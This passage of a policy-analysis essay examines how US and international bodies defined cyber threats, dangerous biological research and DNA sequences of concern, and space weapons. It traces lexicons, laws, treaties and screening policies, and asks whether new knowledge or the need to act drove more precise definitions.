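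The Pentagon's dictionary did not define "weapon", perhaps because the armed forces had hundreds of years of shared experience with conventional weapons and had never needed a definition. A large iron bomb explodes with the same force in a desert or a city, but a cyber weapon depends much more on its surroundings. If the target's operating system differs from the one the developers expected, the code may do nothing or may reveal itself to the enemy. From the early 1990s, some officials spoke of cyber "tools" instead, partly because "weapon" was a sensitive term outside the armed forces and partly because some of them doubted that such things were real weapons.

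The lexicon has no separate definition of a cyber weapon either. It defines a "cyber warfare capability" as something designed to create an effect in cyberspace, and a "cyber weapon system" as an offensive capability that has completed a process called weaponisation. The checklist for this process includes testing, safeguards, trained personnel, a delivery method and a log of each use. Two copies of the same code could therefore fall into different categories if only one had completed the checklist. These definitions suit an armed force managing its own weapons, but they would not help it recognise an enemy's.

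### Degrade, disrupt, destroy

The lexicon did better with "degrade", "disrupt" and "destroy", which the armed forces had used loosely for years. An earlier proposal had defined "degrade" as permanent impairment, partial or total, and "disrupt" as temporary impairment of no stated amount. The lexicon treated all three verbs as forms of denial and described each by scope (which function of which target), level (how much capacity the enemy loses) and time.

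| Term | Level | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade | A stated percentage of capacity | A stated period |
| Disrupt | 100 per cent | Temporary |
| Destroy | 100 per cent | Permanent, or long enough to count as permanent in that campaign |

One sample order in the lexicon is to degrade throughput on all channels of a microwave communications tower by 75 per cent for three hours, beginning at 0630. If the tower normally carries 400 megabits a second, the operators succeed if they hold it to 100 until 0930.

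Now suppose the operators cut the tower off completely at 0630, but the enemy gets it working again at 0845. The enemy loses the same amount of traffic, but under the lexicon this is a disruption, and it may be a serious mistake because the enemy has full communications for the last 45 minutes, perhaps just as the other side's troops arrive. If the order had been to "hit the enemy's communications", the operators could have reported success in both cases.

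Whether an effect counts as destruction or disruption can also depend on scope. If the operators ruin the transmitter and the enemy installs a spare at noon, five and a half hours later, the operators have destroyed a transmitter but only disrupted the link. The order has to make clear whether the target is the transmitter or the link.

The Pentagon could have used percentages and clock times in its orders long before 2009. It could have ordered a 75 per cent reduction in 1984 if anyone had expected to give or receive such an order. But knowledge did play some part, because the authors had to understand how a cyber weapon could fail before they could decide what an order needed to include. They also doubted that the kind of rough estimates made after a bombing raid would be good enough for judging a cyber attack.

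Technical change had even made one older distinction less precise. The Pentagon separated "electronic attack", such as jamming a radar, from "computer network attack", and the label affected who could authorise an operation. As radars and radios became digital, a radio signal that corrupted their data could count as either. One proposal was to merge the two categories, on the grounds that separating them completely would stop one side from doing things it already did.

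The lexicon is also a partial exception to the argument that institutions see new threats through old categories. It drew on the study of munitions and kept words such as "dud" and "misfire", but noted that many cyber operations would cause no damage and that terms for damage would not describe them. It proposed "effects assessment" as the general term, with the traditional "battle damage assessment" as one type. Of its three sample cyber orders, only one, to destroy a hard drive, involved damage. The third was to cut off a cybercafe's internet service for fifteen minutes on each of three evenings.

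### The infection of 2008

Before the lexicon appeared, the Pentagon had already seen the harm that unclear responsibilities could do. In 2008 malicious code spread through its networks. William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, later traced it to a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East.

The code was recognized as a threat, but GAO found that people did not know who was in charge of removing it (GAO-11-75, published in July 2011 as the unclassified version of a 2010 report). The infected network fell under Strategic Command, the individual services and a regional command. Strategic Command and a network operations task force sent conflicting instructions through several channels, and administrators had to work out for themselves which procedures were correct and most urgent. GAO concluded that the confusion had significantly slowed the response.

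The rules made this almost inevitable. One official plan gave Strategic Command the job of directing the defence of all military networks, but also gave regional commanders authority over the forces in their areas. The services owned and ran many of the networks. Of the four questions a threat definition has to answer, the Pentagon struggled mainly with the last two, who decides and what follows.

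GAO also reviewed joint doctrine, the principles and shared terms that guide the services when they work together. At least 16 joint publications discussed cyber topics and eight mentioned "cyberspace operations", but US Joint Forces Command had concluded that none discussed them sufficiently. In personnel records, the commands used 18 different job titles for cyber staff, some of which were probably duplicates. Central Command, in whose region most network attack operations took place, had no full-time planner for them. It borrowed someone from another field and later moved that person to a computer help desk.

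### A new command and its doctrine

The Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in June 2009, and it became fully operational on 31 October 2010. Its 2010 concept of operations divided its work into running military networks, defending them, and conducting offensive operations, which it defined as a separate line of work for the first time. These categories were fairly general. In May 2011 GAO found that the services still could not tell exactly which cyber jobs civilians were allowed to do and wanted more detail on which command would control the people they supplied.

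Agreeing on doctrine took longer. Strategic Command proposed a single publication on cyberspace operations in May 2009. Joint Forces Command worried that it would clash with existing doctrine, and in September the Joint Staff approved only a test version. The finished document, Joint Publication 3-12, came out in February 2013. It copied the lexicon's definitions of "degrade", "disrupt" and "destroy" almost word for word, including the reference to a percentage of capacity. Since the definitions barely changed in those four years, the delay had little to do with anyone learning more about the terms.

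The United States defined its own military cyber operations precisely but left hostile ones vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Operations in DOD Policy and Plans* (2015) called it "an open question" when a cyber attack becomes cyberwar, and described the overall strategy for defending cyberspace as "vague and evolving". By then, an American commander could specify an attack to the nearest percentage point and minute. A year later, officials asked about acts of war were still listing factors without saying how much weight each carried.

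### The Tallinn Manual's effects test

Lawyers went further than officials in defining what the other side might do. In 2009 NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia invited a group of international experts to work out how the existing law of war applied to cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual*, which they published in 2013, defines a cyber attack under the rules on fighting a war as an operation that one can reasonably expect to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

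Opening a dam's gates and drowning a village would clearly pass this test. Flooding a bank's website with traffic, as attackers did in Estonia, would normally fail it. Code that shuts down a power station without breaking anything is harder to classify. Most of the experts counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts, and some also counted a loss that required reinstalling software. Two lawyers could therefore agree about the dam and the bank and still disagree about the power station, but they would know that they disagreed over which losses of function count as damage.

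The manual is less definite about what could start a war. The experts offered factors for judging whether an operation amounts to a use of force, such as its severity and how directly it causes harm, much as American officials did. The experts wrote in a personal capacity, so states are free to ignore them. The Congressional Research Service cites the manual for the view that cyberwar requires destruction, injury or death, and contrasts this with a broader view that includes stealing or corrupting data and disrupting services.

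New knowledge helped the experts less than one might expect. Stuxnet became public in 2010, after they had begun work, and gave them a real case of code damaging machinery. Some of them thought it had reached the threshold of an armed attack, but they could not all agree, even with the broken centrifuges as evidence.

### Information security at the United Nations

States have been discussing definitions at the United Nations since 1998. That December, the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution that invited governments to give their views on several issues, including the definition of basic notions related to information security.

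Russia and China meant something much broader by "information security" than the United States meant by cyber security. In a 2009 agreement, they and four Central Asian states defined information war to include damage to computer systems and efforts to undermine another country's political system or psychologically manipulate its population. In 2011 Russia and China, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed a code of conduct at the UN under which states would cooperate to curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. Western governments objected that this could justify censorship. A foreign website that accused a president of corruption could count as a threat under the Russian and Chinese definition, even if nobody had hacked anything.

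The broader idea covers some real dangers that the American one leaves out. Russia's 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, for example, fits the 2009 definition of information war quite well.

Ignorance explains little of this disagreement. The governments understood one another's positions well enough, but they wanted protection from different things. They made progress mainly where they could leave the disputed terms open. In 2015 a UN group of government experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. A later group, however, confirmed that each state could decide which infrastructure it considered critical. Vagueness helped hold a coalition together, as it had in Washington.

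### The reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, required American officials to define in advance which attacks on private companies would have to be reported. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law to the Colonial Pipeline attack and to SolarWinds, in which hackers entered government and company networks through an update to widely used software. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency.

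Congress left most of the details to CISA, and DLA Piper's *US CIRCIA update CISA proposed regulations released* (2024) notes that CISA's task included clarifying which companies the law covers. CISA's proposed regulations, the *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), ran to more than 400 pages.

The draft often uses numbers to define who must report. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security proposes rule for reporting of cyber incidents*, the draft uses official small-business size limits, which are based on number of employees or annual revenue, and adds criteria that cover certain smaller firms.

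The draft relies more on adjectives to define what they must report. It first defines a "cyber incident" as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the information on it without lawful authority. The word "actually" makes this definition narrower than the one in PPD-41, the 2016 presidential directive, which also covers imminent danger. A company that finds a weakness before anyone has exploited it would not have to report it.

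An incident must then have one of four kinds of impact. Companies have objected to the first two, which are a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability and a serious effect on safety and resilience. The third is disruption of business or industrial operations, as JD Supra's *Navigating Profound Change* summarises it. The fourth is unauthorised access through a supplier, such as a cloud provider or the maker of compromised software, and it has no minimum level of harm. This looks like a direct response to SolarWinds, so the shock probably influenced what the definition covers as well as when it came.

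According to CISA's explanation of the draft, a company would normally have to report an attack that floods its service with traffic and keeps customers from using it for an extended period. It would not have to report a brief outage of a public website that provides no critical service. The lexicon would have specified durations for both. Without them, two compliance officers could disagree about whether a ninety-minute outage must be reported, and they would have only 72 hours to decide.

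SC Media attributes some of CISA's delay in finishing the rule to scheduling problems after a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. CISA also had to fit the rule around reporting requirements that companies already faced. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that this issue had received "a lot of attention", according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino notes that until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

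On 9 November CISA issued a more detailed reporting form, which other organisations can use voluntarily. It records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and describes the attacker's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a framework that security specialists already know. CISA's analysts wanted better data to recognise when several incidents were parts of one campaign. They got more precise categories without waiting for the new legal duty, perhaps because companies have much less reason to oppose a voluntary form.

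### What came just before each definition

The table sets the immediate background to each gain in precision beside any relevant knowledge that was fairly new at the time.

| Gain in precision | What came just before | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon definition of cyberspace, May 2008 | A presidential directive | Possibly the Idaho generator test |
| "Degrade", "disrupt" and "destroy", January 2009 | Plans to use cyber weapons routinely | How such weapons fail |
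| Cyber Command's lines of work, 2010 | A new command, ordered after the 2008 infection | Where responsibilities had overlapped |
| Joint cyber doctrine, February 2013 | The new command and GAO's criticism | Little |
| *Tallinn Manual*, 2013 | The attacks on Estonia and a request from NATO's centre | Stuxnet |
| Draft reporting rule, April 2024 | A legal duty, after two major attacks | How much damage an attacker can do through a supplier |

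The cases support a weaker form of the ignorance explanation. In most of them, people had learned something useful in the previous ten years, and some of that knowledge was included in the text. But new knowledge rarely explains when definitions became more precise. Officials had been able to count hours of lost service since the first warnings, and they began to do so in writing when somebody had to give an order. The shocks mattered mainly because they led to a new command or a new law. This judgement is based on six cases, nearly all of them American. Shocks also teach people things, so it is hard to separate the effect of new knowledge completely from that of the need to act.

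The need to act can't be the whole answer, because the United States has had to respond to foreign cyber attacks and has never defined an act of war in cyberspace. Whether a term gets a precise definition may also depend on how many people have to apply it. Hundreds of planners and operators need to read "degrade" the same way, and thousands of companies will each have to decide whether they have suffered a reportable incident. By contrast, the President decides what is an act of war and can consider each case with advisers. PPD-20 fits this pattern, since its drafters were most specific about hostile attacks where they let the Secretary of Defense respond without the President.

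## Synthetic biology: did precise lists capture the threat that was feared?

Biology had precise official definitions before cyber did. By 1997 an American laboratory could look up whether it needed permission to ship a particular microbe, when the federal government could not have told a power company what counted as a cyber attack. The history of biological threats is therefore a good test of whether a precise definition covers the danger people feared.

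### A ban by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, does not name any microbes. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, because whether a state may hold an agent depends on its purpose for holding it. The treaty therefore allows a vaccine laboratory to keep a flask of anthrax bacteria, but forbids a government to fill a warehouse with them unless it has a peaceful use for that much.

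The Biological Weapons Convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it needed no amendment when researchers made poliovirus from purchased materials in 2002. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* (Warmbrod et al., 2023) describes the treaty as designed to control threats found in nature. That may be what the negotiators had in mind, but the text is broader.

The drawback of a criterion based on purpose is that outsiders can't see purpose. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, partly disguised as civilian research. The treaty has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. During talks in the 1990s on adding inspections, Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities. Other governments feared that anything missing from the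 lists would come to look permitted. The talks collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft, and the criterion still has no list of agents or threshold quantities.

### The select agent list

American law moved towards precise lists after an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because possessing plague was not in itself a crime. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their shipment. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used a listed agent.

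The select agent list names several dozen pathogens and toxins that the health or agriculture secretary considers a severe threat. A laboratory that wants to work with one must register, and its staff must pass a security check. Two inspectors with the same freezer inventory would nearly always agree on which vials the rules cover. All four questions have an answer.

The list protects fairly well against the danger that prompted it, a stranger getting hold of a notorious germ, but does much less about insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters, had access to anthrax through his job. The list also tends to follow events. In October 2005 scientists published a reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, and the health department added it to the list the same month. Nobody could have listed the virus that caused Covid-19, the worst pandemic since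 then, in advance because nobody knew it existed.

Congress also tried a numerical threshold. Its 2004 law against the unauthorised making of smallpox virus covered any virus with more than 85 per cent of the smallpox gene sequence. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, this arguably included vaccinia, the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that filling an innocent order might mean helping to commit a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the provision. A computer can measure a virus's genetic similarity to smallpox, but that similarity is a poor guide to how dangerous the virus is.

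### From a warning to seven kinds of experiment

Intelligence agencies had started to worry about engineered biological agents that would not appear on any list of known diseases. In November 2003 the CIA released *The Darker Bioweapons Future*, a two-page paper based on a discussion among life scientists. It warned that the effects of some engineered agents could be "worse than any disease known to man". The paper set no threshold and did not identify which research might lead to such an agent.

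A committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, made the first serious attempt to identify that research. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), was a response to the anthrax letters and to some unsettling experiments. In one, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that it thought should be reviewed before they began. Most of its members were scientists, and they wanted other scientists to do the reviews, mainly through institutions' existing biosafety committees.

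The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board defined dual use research so broadly that, as Warmbrod et al. point out, almost all research could fit. It therefore added a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", for work reasonably expected to produce something directly misusable. The board had its own list of seven effects, which officials have copied and adjusted ever since.

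| Result of the experiment | 2004 report | Board, 2007 | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that does more harm, spreads more easily, infects new hosts, or escapes vaccines, treatments or detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent turned into a weapon | Yes | In part | In part | In part |
| A more susceptible host population | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The return of an extinct agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
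| A new pathogen | In part | Yes | No | In part |
| Agents covered | Any | Any | 15 named | Any that can cause harm |

The fifth row is the most relevant to the CIA's warning. In 2007 the board explicitly included the creation of a novel pathogen. The 2012 policy was easier to apply because it covered only 15 named agents, but this excluded the novel pathogens that people had feared, since nobody can list a pathogen that does not exist yet.

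### The H5N1 papers

The board's definition had very little effect for four years. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Increasing a pathogen's ability to spread had been on the National Research Council's list since 2004, yet the public dispute began only after the teams had finished the work and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

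In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Influenza experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication. On 30 March the board reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Its members had by then seen revised manuscripts and heard more about the benefits and risks, so they had reasons to change their minds, but the definition had not settled the matter either time.

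The government issued its first policy on dual use research of concern on 29 March, while the board was meeting. Funding agencies had to check their projects against the list of 15 agents and seven effects, and from 2014 universities had duties as well. This fits the pattern in cyber, where definitions gained force when officials had to act. The list also reflected the dispute that produced it, since it included highly pathogenic bird flu but not the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

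### Ranking the dangers

A list of agents gives no indication of which danger deserves the most attention. The Defense Department paid the US National Academies to work this out, and their report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), compared about a dozen things that an attacker might do with the technology. The committee judged each one on four factors:

- how usable the technology is, including its cost and how fast it is improving;
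- how well the result would work as a weapon, including how many people it could harm and how predictably;
- what an attacker would need in expertise, resources and organisation;
- how well a government could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and treat the victims.

The committee was most concerned about people re-creating known viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and engineering microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body. It ranked the creation of entirely new pathogens lower because nobody could reliably predict which features would make a new virus spread or kill, whereas a known virus already works. This ranking partly reversed the emphasis of 2003. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* still cites the finding about known pathogens to argue for checking DNA orders.

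The committee included expertise and organisation in its assessment, and so took account of the tacit knowledge that critics said earlier assessments had ignored. It also identified the technical obstacles whose removal would change the ranking, which is what officials should do if ignorance is really why they are not more definite. But the ranking was relative and rested on expert judgement. A high rank did not mean that an attack was likely, and it created no duty. The committee also did not assess whether any real group intended an attack. The Pentagon's framework left out purpose, which is the treaty's test. The committee concluded that lists such as the select agent list would not be enough to manage the risks of synthetic biology.

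### What counts as a dangerous piece of DNA?

Companies that make DNA to order routinely apply a threat definition. When a customer sends in a genetic sequence, the company has to decide whether it could be part of something dangerous. The industry uses the term "sequence of concern" for a sequence that should trigger a closer look at the customer.

After the 2001 attacks, one American company, Blue Heron, began checking orders against the genomes of select agents. Other firms had no such system. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, which embarrassed the whole industry. Several firms formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for sensible and well-defined regulation before anything bad happened. They saw the smallpox law as a warning of the kind of regulation they might otherwise get.

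Epstein and colleagues describe a brief "standards war" that followed in 2009. One group of companies wanted human experts to examine any worrying match. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a fixed list, which would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two firms withdrew the plan within months. That November the US Department of Health and Human Services published its own draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and in 2010 issued the final version as voluntary advice.

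Screeners can define a sequence of concern by its source organism or by its function. In the anthrax bacterium, for example, one gene codes for part of the toxin that kills people, while others help build the machinery every cell uses to make proteins. Under a simple definition by organism, all of these genes are suspect. Under a definition by function, only the toxin gene is, but a similarly harmful gene from an unlisted organism would be suspect too.

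Screening by organism is much easier than screening by function, because officials already have lists of regulated organisms. The advisory board suggested exploring a function-based approach in 2006, but biologists could not agree on how to identify the relevant sequences. Health department guidance in 2023 combined the two approaches. It covered sequences that best matched a regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism also had them, and it recommended adding any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity "as soon as it is practical". *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* criticises such definitions for leaving companies to decide what qualifies. Companies lose customers if they are too strict and may break the rules if they are too lax. *ADAPT* argues that without a workable definition, governments can enforce only screening by organism.

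In 2026 a consortium of DNA companies, software developers and scientists measured how much existing definitions of sequences of concern differed (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026, *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*). The consortium wanted a definition that would lead different organisations to equivalent decisions, which is also what the two-officials test requires. It ran about 1.1 million sequences through four independently developed screening systems. The sequences came from controlled pathogens and toxins, their harmless relatives, and common laboratory organisms, and the systems agreed on 80.5 per cent of them.

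That number overstates how well the systems agree, because the harmless relatives were easy to classify. On sequences from the controlled organisms and toxins, agreement fell to 52.8 per cent. Outright disputes, in which one system flagged a sequence and another cleared it, made up only 8.5 per cent. In most of the remaining 39 per cent or so, biologists don't yet understand the gene well enough to judge it. This is much better evidence for the ignorance explanation than anything in the history of cyber definitions. A committee can't decide whether a gene is dangerous if nobody knows what it does, whereas counting the hours of a blackout required no new discovery.

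The consortium then wrote rules for deciding which sequences to flag. These reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 per cent for controlled viruses but by only 10.7 per cent overall. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) got more reassuring results in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, a test in which every screening tool was at least 97 per cent accurate. However, NIST built the test from existing recommendations, so it probably contained fewer hard cases. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the tools were right, as Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they have a commercial interest in the answer but also know which rules a company can apply.

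### From advice to a condition of funding

The White House first imposed a duty related to screening in April 2024, with a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screened their orders. The framework kept the definition based on regulated organisms until October 2026, when the definition was due to widen. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

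The new U.S. DNA screening policy took until 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and use screening systems that NIST has tested. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

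The US policy on synthetic DNA is precise about duties and penalties, but the definition of a sequence of concern is still to come. NIST has to maintain the list and the algorithm that determine what counts as one, and its work depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, reports that Drew Endy, a founder of synthetic biology, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but noted that NIST has a lot to do in very little time. In the same article, the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall objected that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and neglects other ways of making a dangerous pathogen.

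The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers. The big DNA suppliers want more regulation, whereas many companies wanted the cyber reporting rule to cover fewer firms. FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), signed by American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI companies, asks Congress to make screening a legal requirement. Firms that already pay for screening compete with firms that don't, so a broad rule would cost them less than a narrow one.

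### Dangerous gain-of-function research

The H5N1 dispute also made "gain of function" a political phrase. Geneticists use it for a mutation that gives a gene's product a new or stronger effect. In policy debates it came to mean work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people than anything found in nature, although Warmbrod et al. note that the term has no standard definition. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The White House had to name SARS and MERS, which are both coronavirus diseases, because the 2012 list left them out.

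The pause ended in 2017, when the health department adopted a narrower test. It would review work expected to produce an enhanced pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make them seriously ill. The difference between this test and the ordinary meaning of "gain of function" caused years of argument after covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, where NIH had helped to pay for coronavirus research. In May 2024 a House subcommittee asked NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, whether the agency had funded gain-of-function research there. He replied that it depended on the definition, because NIH had funded such research in the generic sense, but the rules did not cover that work.

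That same month the White House issued a new policy that covered many more agents and kept a special category for potential pandemic pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order, which told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

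The policy's drafters describe it as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. They kept the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word but removed the 15 agents. The policy bars federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work could have "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the effects. Creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, counts as making an agent more harmful. The policy therefore covers at least one kind of organism that has never existed, which the 2012 list could not do.

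The policy's broader coverage made it less precise. It defines significant negative consequences as an event with "a substantially negative outcome", which is close to circular, although one of its examples is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. It bans research that poses a substantial risk, but research that only has the potential to produce one of the effects can still get funding after a review. Research has that potential if experts would expect the effect with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy attaches no number to either the substantial risk or the non-trivial likelihood, so readers can interpret them differently, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did with "a serious possibility".

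Reviewers might disagree about tuberculosis research. A team that wants to know how a new drug could fail may need to study bacteria that have become resistant to it, and conferring resistance is one of the seven effects. One reviewer might approve the project because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, while another might refuse because a resistant strain could escape. Agencies suspended 40 projects under the executive order in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of such research, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

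The policy is much clearer about who decides. Researchers must state in writing whether their work qualifies, their institution checks doubtful cases, and a single national body reviews those that might be fundable. A researcher who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Faced with that penalty and such loose wording, a cautious scientist may avoid the subject. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the broad categories will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats".

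Scientists wrote the early versions of the definition, mostly in response to experiments that had alarmed other scientists, but the 2026 wording comes largely from a presidential order issued after a pandemic that some people blame on a laboratory. That origin may explain why the new definition is strictest about federally funded laboratories. It does not ban privately funded work, and it generally permits designing new agents on a computer as long as nobody makes them.

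The select agent rules remain in force, so a laboratory that works with plague must now comply with both a precise list and a vague standard. Agencies had until mid-November to explain how they would apply the standard, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the national review body are in place.

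## Space: can a threat be defined while every power wants the capability?

States still haven't agreed on what a space weapon is, likely in part because the leading space powers all want some of the capabilities that a definition might restrict. Ignorance is probably not the main obstacle, since engineers have known for decades how to disable a satellite, whereas biologists often don't know what an unfamiliar gene does. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union repeatedly tested satellites that could destroy other satellites, and the United States shot down one of its own satellites with a missile in 1985. If the powers' interests are the obstacle, each power's proposals would probably leave out the weapons it relies on, and states that would lose by a definition would probably reject it, however clear it was.

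### What the Outer Space Treaty left open

The Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967, bars its members from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or stationing them anywhere else in space. It also bars them from testing weapons or building military bases on the Moon. It does not stop a state from putting a gun on a satellite. Christopher Ford, then the American assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, points out in *Arms Control in Outer Space* (2020) that the treaty contained little about other kinds of military rivalry.

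It also does not define "weapon" or "peaceful purposes". Governments settled the meaning of "peaceful" largely through practice. According to Gleason and Hays (2021), most have since the 1960s accepted the American view that military satellites for communication, navigation and surveillance are peaceful because they are not aggressive.

Even the nuclear ban had a gap. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, disclosed that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a system that would send a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had completed one orbit. For that reason, he did not consider the system a violation.

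The treaty also does not define where space begins. The Soviet Union later proposed a boundary at about 100 kilometres, but the United States has opposed fixing one. American delegates told the UN's space committee in 2001 that the lack of a boundary had caused no legal or practical problems, and that nobody could predict the consequences of drawing an artificial line. Washington had a more specific reason for caution in the early years of spaceflight, because its spy satellites flew over the Soviet Union and an argument about how high a country's airspace reached might have given Moscow grounds to object.

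When the Pentagon re-established US Space Command in 2019, it made the new command responsible for everything at altitudes of 100 kilometres and above. American officials could set a boundary for space when they had to divide work among their own commands, but they did not want one that other governments could hold them to.

### Why almost anything can be a space weapon

Satellites are fragile and move at several kilometres a second, so even a light collision can wreck one. Ford argues that anything able to manoeuvre in space can therefore work as a weapon. Radio transmitters can too, because they can jam the signals that control a satellite.

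Repair satellites are the standard example of a space technology that could also be a weapon. Companies want to extend the lives of ageing satellites by sending up spacecraft with robotic arms to refuel or fix them. Britt (2024), in *The PPWT and Ongoing Challenges to Arms Control in Space*, notes that the capabilities needed to repair a satellite could also be used to destroy it. An arm that can replace a fuel tank can presumably snap off an antenna. Missile defence raises the same problem, because an interceptor that can hit a warhead above the atmosphere may also be able to hit a satellite. In 2008, the United States destroyed a satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor.

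These difficulties are real, but governments have also used them selectively. In talks with the United States on limiting anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union insisted on including the US space shuttle. It regarded the shuttle as a weapon because the shuttle could capture or inspect satellites. According to Ford, the Soviet Union was secretly developing its own shuttle at the time.

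*Alternatives to a space weapons treaty* (Weeden, 2009) describes an American example. A senior Pentagon official had said that the US Air Force was funding no space weapons programmes. Arms control advocates called this false, citing ground-based missile defences and small experimental satellites. Weeden found three meanings of "space weapon" in use: something in orbit that strikes the ground, something that strikes other objects in space, and anything that can attack a satellite. The official was probably right under the first meaning and almost certainly wrong under the third.

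### Harrison's six categories

Todd Harrison, then at the think tank CSIS, tried to make such arguments easier to follow by classifying the weapons. His *International Perspectives on Space Weapons* (2020) sorts them by where they start, where they have their effect, and whether they work by physical impact (kinetic) or by other means. The table gives one system for each of the six combinations and its status according to Harrison's *Threats to Space Systems and Protecting Space Systems from Attack* (2022).

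| Path | Kinetic | Non-kinetic |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to space | A missile launched from the ground that hits a satellite. Demonstrated by the United States, Russia, China and India | A ground transmitter that jams the signals going up to a satellite. Demonstrated by several states |
| Space to space | A satellite that rams another. Tested repeatedly by the Soviet Union | A satellite that damages another's electronics with high-powered microwaves. No public example |
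| Space to Earth | Metal rods dropped on a target from orbit. No public example | A laser in orbit that destroys a rising missile. No public example |

Harrison leaves out weapons that never enter space and have their effect on Earth, such as a cruise missile fired at a satellite's ground station. The scheme is useful mainly for showing what a government's preferred definition omits. For example, a state that denies having space weapons may mean only that it has nothing in the bottom row.

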